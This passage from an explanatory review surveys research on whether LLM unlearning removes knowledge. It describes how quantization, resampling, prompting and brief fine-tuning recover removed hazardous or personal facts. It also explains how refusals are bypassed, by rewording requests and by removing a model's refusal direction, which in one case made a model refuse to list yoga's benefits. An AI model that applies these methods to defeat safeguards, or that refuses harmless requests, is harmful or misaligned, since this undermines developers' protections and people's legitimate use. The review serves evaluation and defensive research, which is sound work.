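| Rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −26.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Different name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Something in common | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
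| Back from a negation | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

Task Vector looks fairly effective on chains, with a forget quality of 63.5%, but its forget quality is only 27.6% on reasoning back from a negation. Qian and colleagues conclude that a developer who tests only direct questions and chains can greatly overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

A low forget quality score doesn't always mean that the model remembers the fact. One Harry Potter question printed in the paper is what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and some unnamed person won't. You don't need to have read the books to work out that this person isn't Dumbledore's student. Elimination questions have the same weakness if they list all the possibilities. Unlearning a fact shouldn't change answers like these, so a low score would be the right result.

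High scores can also mislead. After AS, the model lost only 5.8% of its accuracy on direct questions, so nearly all the facts were still accessible, but it lost 71.0% on elimination questions. It must have lost something other than the facts, perhaps the ability to handle questions worded that way. RMU shows a similar pattern, and a general loss of reasoning can't explain it, because the model kept 99.2% of its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The negative scores mean that accuracy rose after unlearning. AS is unlikely to have taught the model any of these facts, so the negative scores probably also reflect a change in how it answers.

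Chain questions, such as the Louis Joseph question, did not reliably get around unlearning. Across three models and six methods, forget quality was lower for chain questions than for direct questions in 10 of 18 comparisons and higher in the other 8. With Task Vector, it was higher for all three models. Answering a chain question requires a second fact and the ability to combine it with the unlearned one, so damage to that second fact or to that ability would also raise forget quality.

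### Sampling, key words and lower precision

Qian and colleagues then tried three ways of recovering answers that unlearning had removed, none of which tells the model the answer.

The simplest way to recover an unlearned answer is to ask several times. In the main test, the program always picked the most likely next token, so unlearning could succeed just by making the right answer the second most likely. In the recovery test, the program picked tokens at random, favouring the more likely ones. It answered each question five times, and one right answer counted as a recovery. An answer with a probability of 20% would appear at least once in five tries 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

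Another way to recover an unlearned answer is to repeat the question's key words. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* finds these words by removing each one in turn and measuring how much less likely the original model's answer becomes. After unlearning, the model often stops relying on them, but an added instruction to focus on them can restore the answer. In one example, the model got a question wrong because it ignored the word "Northern", and got it right when the instruction repeated that word. On average, such instructions recovered between 30.7% and 54.4% of the lost answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 15.3% to 33.8% for repeated sampling.

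However, the researchers tried different combinations of key words for each question, which gave the model extra chances to be right. Qian and Zhang, who worked on both papers, allowed one attempt per question in the new benchmark. Repeated sampling then recovered more answers than key words did in 26 of 36 comparisons.

The third way is to lower the numerical precision of the weights, which developers often do anyway to make a model cheaper to run. Qian and colleagues used a 4-bit version, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Unlearning methods usually change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding can undo the change. If the levels are 0.1 apart, for example, an original weight of 0.31 and an unlearned weight of 0.34 both become 0.3.

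The table shows the percentage of lost answers that came back in Llama 3.1, first for direct questions and then for multi-step ones.

| | Repeated sampling | Key words | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 / 56.3 | 51.9 / 62.5 | 85.7 / 88.5 |
| NPO | 49.2 / 59.1 | 30.9 / 34.0 | 82.3 / 81.8 |
| Task Vector | 32.6 / 44.0 | 12.9 / 16.6 | 39.0 / 47.1 |
| PALU | 4.0 / 5.9 | 0.9 / 2.4 | 4.0 / 12.9 |
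| RMU | 73.5 / 76.3 | 59.2 / 59.6 | 59.2 / 76.3 |
| AS | 78.1 / 66.7 | 78.9 / 59.7 | 55.9 / 49.3 |

The lower-precision results are the paper's best evidence that knowledge survived. After gradient ascent and NPO, rounding the weights restored more than 80% of the lost answers to direct questions, with the same prompt and a single attempt. Most of this knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights, because rounding adds no information about the facts and guessing is unlikely to produce so many right answers. The high rates for AS are weaker evidence, because AS had removed so few direct answers.

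Qian and colleagues also conclude that answers to multi-step questions are often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. The recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and tied in two, but in half of those 40 the gap was under five percentage points. AS was the main exception. With key words, 78.9% of direct answers came back in Llama 3.1, but only 59.7% of multi-step ones.

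PALU resisted recovery best in Llama 3.1, where at most 12.9% of answers were recovered. But the unlearned model's score on Big-Bench Hard fell to 49.9% of the original model's, and weaker reasoning may make it fail a multi-step question even if it still has the fact. Qian and colleagues also report a forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on this model, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where its best score is 80.6% and its score on direct questions is 21.0%.

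### Whether "Europe" means that the model remembers France

Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly blocks direct routes to a fact and has little effect on the connections around it. The Louis Joseph question isn't enough by itself to establish this. His name sounds French, so a model that had never learned anything about him might guess Europe. The model could also have lost the exact fact but kept a vaguer one, such as that he lived in Europe. In that case unlearning mostly worked, since "Europe" leaves dozens of possible countries.

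Repeated sampling makes lucky guesses more likely. A model that picked at random from the six inhabited continents would be right at least once in five attempts about 60% of the time (1 − (5/6)⁵). The benchmark's answers are more varied than that, so the effect would usually be smaller. The grading is also lenient, because a reply counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, even in a list of several answers.

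To settle this, we would need to ask the same questions of a model retrained without the unlearned facts. Such retraining is hard for facts about real people but easy for facts about invented ones. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did it with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The researchers taught one copy of a model about all the fictional authors, and another copy about all except those that the first would later unlearn.

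Their results show how much difference the comparison makes. They scored answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. For a Llama model with three billion weights, the score was 0.926 before unlearning and 0.357 after NPO, which gives a surviving share of 39%. But the copy that had never learned about those authors scored 0.386, presumably because many of the words in an answer are predictable from the question. A fairer measure subtracts that score from the other two:

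(U − N) / (B − N)

B is the score before unlearning, U is the score after it, and N is the score of the model that never learned the facts. For NPO, this gives about −5%, so there's no sign that anything survived. For UNDIAL, another method, the same calculation reduces the surviving share from 50% to 14%.

Qian and colleagues have no such comparison, but they could make one by writing multi-step questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and asking both models. For real people, an easier check would be to ask about made-up people with similar names, and to have the model pick the exact country from a list of European ones. If the model said "Europe" just as often for an invented Louis Joseph, the original answer would not be evidence of what the model remembers.

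A ROUGE score can also be too low. The method that Yu and colleagues propose, also called Cascade, lowers the score to 0.018, far below that of the model that never learned the facts, so the unlearned model's answers are unlike those of a model that doesn't know them. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's altered behaviour can reveal what its developer made it forget.

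### Prompts that testers call "indirect"

Multi-step questions usually name the person and leave out the fact. Testers also try to leave out the name, but the labels they give these prompts can be misleading. Yu and colleagues tested Cascade with "indirect" prompts that all contain the author's full name. One TOFU question describes a leadership writer born in Taipei on a particular date and asks for her name. The "indirect" version, "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa", gives the answer away. Yu and colleagues' "clue" prompts either repeat the whole question or leave out its last quarter.

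After unlearning with Cascade, 0.10% of replies across all prompt types contained the exact answer. This is weak evidence that the unlearning withstands new descriptions, because the prompts include few of them. With NPO the rate was zero, although its replies overlapped much more with the correct answers than Cascade's did.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) uses some similar labels but also includes a better test. Its method, ERUF, finds a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts about one person from prompts about others, then trains the model to weaken that pattern. The prompts used to find the pattern fall into five categories, all of which use the person's name. "Implicit" prompts ask whether a stated fact about the person is true, and "reasoning" prompts ask, for example, how something affected the person's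 career.

A separate test gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, prompts that leave out the target's full name. The targets were 11 musical acts, including Taylor Swift and Eminem. The table shows how often the reply contained the target's name or a known alias.

| Prompt | Before unlearning | After ERUF | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a profile, by name | 61.4% | 1.4% | 2% |
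| Alias or partial name | 57.8% | 7.9% | 14% |
| Quiz-style clue | 37.9% | 9.1% | 24% |
| Description with the name masked | 16.7% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Description only | 18.8% | 9.7% | 52% |

ERUF almost eliminates the name from replies when the prompt includes it, but when the prompt only describes the person, the name still appears at about half the original rate. This resembles the results for MACE and erased objects in Stable Diffusion and may have a similar cause, since ERUF also starts from prompts that contain the name. The rows for aliases and clues are less reliable, because a reply could repeat a name from the prompt. One alias prompt uses "T. Swift", and one clue mentions "Slim Shady", Eminem's alter ego. The plain descriptions avoid this problem, but the original model identified the person from them less than a fifth of the time.

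Mahmood and colleagues emphasise a broader measure of recovery, which fell from 63.9% to 20.2% over all the prompts. A reply counts as recovery if it contains the name, if it contains at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gives associated words a probability of at least 2%. On this measure, the surviving share is 17% for requests by name and 30% for descriptions, a much smaller difference. But a model could produce words associated with a singer without identifying the singer described, so checking for the name is the better test of identification.

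### Facts that follow from other facts

Removing a fact completely may not keep it secret, because other facts can imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, a user can ask for both facts and infer the unlearned one without the model doing any of the reasoning.

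Wu and colleagues call it deep unlearning when no such deduction remains possible. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed and R a set of logical rules. Let Ω stand for everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules. A method deeply unlearns the fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

The target may follow from the remaining facts in several ways, and there may be several sets of facts whose removal would block them all. Wu and colleagues consider every such set U* that contains no unnecessary facts, and measure how much of the best-covered one the method removed:

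Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

If recall is 100%, nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Anything lower leaves at least one route open.

One test of whether models can still deduce an unlearned fact used 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, with 48 rules for deducing one fact from another. It compared gradient ascent, NPO, Task Vector and the method Eldan and Russinovich used to make a model forget Harry Potter. All four could remove a single target fact without much other damage. To block the deductions as well, they had to remove so much that the model lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts, though larger models did better.

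Whether failing this test counts as a failure of unlearning depends on the goal. A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child, but with the other two facts, would also fail, just as a user can rebuild "tiger" from "big", "striped" and "cat". Failing is acceptable if the developer only has to remove the influence of one document, but not if the family wants the relationship kept private. The rules also treat likely conclusions as certain. For example, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

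FaithUn, a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to real people. According to Qian and colleagues, it has 664 basic questions about 200 famous people and 1,714 multi-step questions that depend on the same facts. They cite it for the example of a model that can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in. FaithUn also includes 4,671 questions about unrelated facts that have the same answer. These can show whether a model has just stopped saying "American", which it should still be able to say about other people.

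Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the least costly way to block the deductions. Their example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for routes like these and records how confident the model is in each fact along the way. It then removes the target fact along with the set C of supporting facts that breaks every route at the lowest total confidence:

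C* = arg min Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

Here u(t) is the model's confidence in the fact t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this confidence is 0.9 for Arthur being Ron's father, 0.7 for Arthur being Ginny's father, 0.8 for Molly being Ron's mother, and 0.6 for Molly being Ginny's mother. The choice with the lowest total confidence is to remove both facts about Ginny, which add up to 1.3.

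Wang and colleagues tested models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They report that a target fact remains easy to infer if unlearning leaves its supporting facts in place, and that removing all of those facts badly damages the model. DUMIC blocks the inference with less damage, but only along the routes that its search finds. It also removes facts that nobody asked to remove, which in the example would include who Ginny's parents are.

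## Unlearned hazardous knowledge and brief retraining

Knowledge that might help someone build a weapon runs through whole fields of science, so a developer cannot list it all and work out what to remove, as they could with the facts about one fictional family. Researchers instead train the model to unlearn a large body of text on the subject, then test it on a sample of questions. Many also retrain the model briefly afterward to see what knowledge returns, since anyone who downloads an open model can do the same.

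### WMDP and RMU

The questions usually come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is related to hazardous topics but harmless in itself. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on computer security. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. WMDP also includes text that developers can use to make a model unlearn this knowledge, taken from research papers and from pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

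A model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The paper discards every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868.

The researchers who created WMDP also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), one of the six methods in the multi-step tests. Its loss has two parts:

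L = E_{x∈D_f} Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α E_{x∈D_r} Σ_t ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers that one layer outputs for the token t, and h₀(t) is the list it output before unlearning. D_f is the hazardous text and D_r is ordinary text. The vector u is a random direction that the developer picks once, and c sets how far to push the layer's output along it. The first term moves the output for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless pattern. The second term keeps the output for ordinary text as it was, and α balances the two.

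Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights. Its WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.3%.

The model may still hold hazardous knowledge, even though it seems to have forgotten almost all of it. A model that lacked the knowledge could still beat guessing by using clues such as the length of the answers, so a score this close to guessing suggests that RMU disrupts how the model handles these questions. The training also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. For two close relatives of RMU, Dang and colleagues changed weights in only three early layers, so any facts stored in later layers should still be there.

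### Why the test uses facts that the retraining leaves out

If a model can answer hazardous questions again after retraining on hazardous text, it may have learned the answers from that text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that avoids this problem. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, which they divide at random into two groups, T and V. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help the model guess those in V.

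Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of 100 events. The tester retrains it on 80 of them and holds back 20, each with four possible years. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Held-out dates correct |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16 of 20 |
| After unlearning | 5 of 20 |
| After retraining on the other 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Model that never learned any of the dates, after the same retraining | 5 of 20 |

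The retraining data didn't include the 20 dates, and the last row shows that retraining doesn't make them easier to guess. The chance of guessing at least 15 correctly is about four in a million, so the unlearned model must have kept most of the dates in its weights. Retraining on the other 80 probably reversed a general tendency not to answer such questions, which unlearning had introduced for all 100.

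Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had fully unlearned the date should end up with weights that don't predictably differ. In mathematical terms, if Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero:

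I(U(θ), Y) = 0

If a model retrained on some of the unlearned facts scores well above chance on the held-out ones, unlearning did not remove the knowledge. A score near chance is inconclusive, because unlearning may have suppressed each fact separately, in which case retraining on some facts would not reveal the others.

### What Deeb and Roger found

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on text to be kept, and training on wrong answers. Their main model was Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The facts included dates from the 20th century, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. In each test, they retrained on 628 facts and held back 157. They measured

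recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 70.4%. Subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing lowers the rate to 83%.

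Retraining on WMDP's multiple-choice questions could also teach a model to pick the longest answer, which would raise its score on held-out questions without any recall. Questions about dates reduce this problem because the answers are years, which are all the same length. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on dates with Llama 3.1, which scored 68.4% originally, 33.0% after RMU and 64.3% after retraining.

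Deeb and Roger checked their method in two ways. First, they invented birth years for people with random names and retrained a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out years, so the retraining revealed little or nothing about them. Second, they built a model that certainly still had the facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those years by training only the second half. Its accuracy on the suppressed years was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

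Invented facts were easier to unlearn permanently. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that facts learned in brief extra training are superficial and easy to reverse. This matters for TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, because a model must also be taught its facts before it can unlearn them. Even if NPO removes all trace of a fictional author, it may leave much of what a model learned in its original training.

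### Recovery after RMU in newer tests

RMU is still vulnerable to retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP by 48.4% of its original value, and a fixed amount of retraining then raised it by 27.4 percentage points. They also report that the most destructive methods reduced accuracy to chance, a fall of 55% to 59%. If chance was 25%, the original accuracy was roughly 56% to 61%, and RMU had removed 27 to 29 points. By this estimate, retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

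The retraining probably didn't teach the model many of these answers. Three other methods had barely changed the model, and the same retraining raised the resulting models' scores by at most 0.6 points, though they presumably still got around 40% of the questions wrong. If the retraining had taught many answers, these models should have improved more.

The most destructive methods appeared to resist retraining. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and two other methods regained at most 1.2 points. But gradient ascent had also increased the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts the next word) on Wikipedia text about a thousandfold. A model this damaged may fail to recover because it no longer works properly, regardless of what facts remain in its weights.

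TRIAGE is mainly a way to find out where unlearning changed a model. For each weight θ_i and a collection of texts C, it calculates

F_i(C) = (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} (∂L(x)/∂θ_i)²

where L(x) is the model's error in predicting the text x. This measures how much the error depends on that weight. Ataee and Triantafillou compare these values before and after unlearning for three kinds of text. RMU changed them by 7.05% for hazardous text, 6.04% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.24% for Wikipedia. RMU therefore spares general text but hardly distinguishes hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Accuracy on questions about virology, college biology and computer security fell by 27.9%.

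Across the 11 models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, those with larger internal changes for hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65), so a larger change didn't mean more thorough removal. This pattern is partly expected, since a model can only regain accuracy it has lost.

### Restoring biology with text about computer security

Dang and colleagues provide an even clearer case of a model recovering knowledge without being retaught it. They made Zephyr unlearn biology and computer security together, using a method closely related to RMU that also pushes the model's activity in a random direction. They then fine-tuned the model on five of the unlearned texts from one subject and tested it on both subjects.

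| | Biology score | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After five biology texts | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After five security texts | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Retraining on five pages about computer security more than doubled the model's biology score. Those pages can't have taught it that much biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already. After we subtract 25 points for guessing, the security texts restored 85% of the original biology score. The biology texts restored 47% of the security score, a weaker result, but still hard to explain as learning.

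The recovery may depend on the two subjects having been unlearned together. The same random direction disturbed both, so undoing the disturbance for one could undo it for the other. The recovery also depended on which direction was used. Dang and colleagues tried meaningful directions, such as one they associated with truthful answers. With that direction, five security texts raised the biology score only from 29.7% to 34.3%. Larger samples raised it more, and they report that, in general, small numbers of texts brought full recovery.

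They also tried up to 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which restored nothing, but harmless text has worked in other studies. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites Hu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can recover unlearned information, an effect known as benign relearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text is perpendicular to what it was before. The results may differ because of the unlearning method or the amount of training, as the Wikipedia fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was much longer. When harmless text restores hazardous knowledge, it is strong evidence that the model had kept that knowledge. It also means that a company could accidentally remove a safeguard while adapting a model to its own documents.

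### Unlearning in directions that retraining rarely restores

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why retraining works so fast. A model's internal activity varies a lot in a few directions, the dominant components, and only a little in the many others, the minor components. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component k:

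recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activity along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cT is 1, a component with a variance of 4 would recover 98% of the way, and one with a variance of 0.1 would recover only 10%.

Their method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), therefore subtracts the dominant components from the model's activity before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and MLP Breaking, which resembles circuit breaking. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from each training update. The table shows scores after unlearning and scores on held-out questions after retraining, following Deeb and Roger's design.

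| | Security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

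MCU barely helps RMU on its own. The best combination has a biology score of 26.4% after retraining, close to guessing, and an MMLU score within a point of the original. But most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking comes from CIR, which lowers the security score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding MCU lowers it further, to 31.6%.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which for security shrinks from 17.0 points to 5.7 when they add MCU. Half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining, so the gap exaggerates the benefit and the final scores are the better comparison. The choice of directions still seems to matter. When they subtracted the same number of random directions instead, the security score after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

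Despite these results, the knowledge may still be in the model, just harder to recover. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, retraining for 20 times as many steps would raise recovery of the minor component in the example from 10% to 86%. They argue separately that even unlimited retraining can't reliably rebuild minor components, because its effects on them tend to cancel out. They didn't test other ways of recovering answers, such as lowering the precision of the weights, which restored most of what gradient ascent had suppressed in the multi-step tests.

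### Leaving the hazardous text out of training

A model that never saw the hazardous text gives a baseline for how fast retraining can teach what the text contains. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version sent some of those documents to a classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless.

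On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did somewhat better than models with circuit breaking. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models scored at chance. This result fits the idea that they lacked the knowledge but could still use clues in the options.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on WMDP's biology papers for the full 10,000 steps, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards that developers add after training. This difference in speed is evidence that those safeguards left knowledge behind, even though the biology papers, unlike Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning data, covered the subject of the test.

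The baseline depends on how the developer filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares RMU with several kinds of filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, recovering the suppressed ability took 13 times as much text after removing individual tokens from the training data as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after removing whole documents. With a difference as small as the second, speed alone would be poor evidence of retained knowledge. Filtering whole documents may have left a good deal of relevant text in the training data. The shape of the recovery is better evidence, since the RMU model improved almost immediately and the filtered models improved gradually.

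Slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. Glarou and Jaggi added gradient ascent to filtering, which more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning at every model size, compared with filtering alone or RMU. If a model learns a subject more slowly than one trained on almost nothing about it, something must be obstructing the learning. A similar obstacle could slow the recovery of knowledge that is still in the model.

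*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the question from ordinary language models to ESM-2 models, which work with protein sequences. It trains them on data filtered to different degrees and measures how much compute they need to regain the lost ability. Earlier work on Evo 2, a DNA model, lacked such a comparison. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on data its developers had left out improved some of its abilities, but without an unfiltered version, nobody could tell how much the filtering had taken away.

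Even the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* has limits. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP and its texts cost over $200,000 to make.

### When the prompt contains the missing knowledge

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that a user provides. A test of this used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two safeguards complement each other. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt.

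A right answer from a filtered model in this test provides almost no evidence about its weights, and a detailed indirect prompt has a milder form of the same problem. Retraining can avoid it because a tester can choose retraining facts unrelated to the held-out ones, as Deeb and Roger did, or even take them from another subject. But retraining also changes the weights, so the recovered answers are evidence about the earlier model only if a model without the knowledge would have gained less from the same retraining.

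Retraining can also recover knowledge that prompts do not. Dang and colleagues searched for a string of more than 100 tokens that would make their unlearned model answer biology questions again. The best string raised the model's score from 26.8% to 30.1%, while fine-tuning on five texts raised it to 59.0%. They suggest that the disturbed activity gives an automated search little to guide it. People may do better. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which handwritten jailbreaks worked on a model with RMU that had resisted many automated attacks.

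## Chat models that refuse or deny: safety training and Chinese political censorship

Researchers agree that refusal training leaves knowledge in place, though they disagree about how often unlearning removes it. When a model denies a fact, it is harder to tell whether the model knows it. Chat models from Chinese developers often give false answers about events that the Chinese government censors. A model may do this because training suppressed a fact it had learned, or because its training data contained the falsehood.

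### Why rewording can get past a refusal

Safety training covers only a small sample of the requests a model should decline, while general training covers a vast range of languages, formats and ways of asking. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that many jailbreaks exploit this gap. A model may easily process a request in an unusual form even if its safety training included nothing like it. A prompt that describes a forbidden thing without naming it can therefore get past the refusal if the safety training mostly used requests that named it.

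Changing the answer format can also make a request unfamiliar. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal weakens when a question from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, must be answered with a multiple-choice letter. This helps testers, since a model that would refuse to explain an answer may still pick the right one. But a low refusal rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats open-ended ones.

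### A direction in the model's activity that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a model's internal activity controls much of its refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

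r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They did this at every layer, for the tokens that come just after the instruction, and kept the r that worked best on a separate set of instructions. To test whether it really controls refusal, they added r to the model's activity on harmless requests and removed it from the activity on harmful ones. If x is the activity at some point in the model and r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, removal means

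x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Suppose a model has only two numbers per token, and they average (6, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (5, 0), and removing that direction turns (6, 2) into (0, 2). The first number is now always 0, so it carries no information, while the second is unchanged.

The experiment covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Unaltered, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer. Adding it increased refusals, and one of Google's Gemma models then refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

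On another set of 159 harmful requests, removal raised the compliance rate of Alibaba's Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from zero to 22.6% with Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without the system prompt, the rate after removal was 79.9%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two model families respond differently to system-level instructions in general, but they don't have a full explanation.

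Their method uses harmful requests but no answers to them, so whatever the altered models wrote about these subjects came from what they had already learned. The models also did about as well as before on most general tests. Llama 3 70B, for instance, scored 79.8% on MMLU, down from 79.9%. The scoring doesn't show how much of their writing was accurate, because it checked for harmful content and not for correct facts. One printed example is a defamatory article about an unnamed president, which any fluent model could invent.

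Later work has revised the idea that there is only one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because a task is beyond the model's abilities, or because a request is unclear. The directions differ, and those for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of them has much the same effect of making the model refuse more in general, even when requests are harmless. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

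None of this contradicts the original experiment, because removing one direction can disable most refusals even if others exist. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof of such a direction.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues also warn that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harm and refusal separately. They compared a model's activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the request, activity was similar across harmful requests, including those the model went on to answer. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so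 a harmful request that it would answer resembled a harmless one.

To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things, researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activity in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it in the refusal direction generally did not.

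The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a signal that only triggered refusals would have favoured "No". The continued "No" answers are weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word, as a reader pointed out under the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. If the refusal direction makes such words more likely, the model could keep answering "No" whether or not its assessment of the request had changed.

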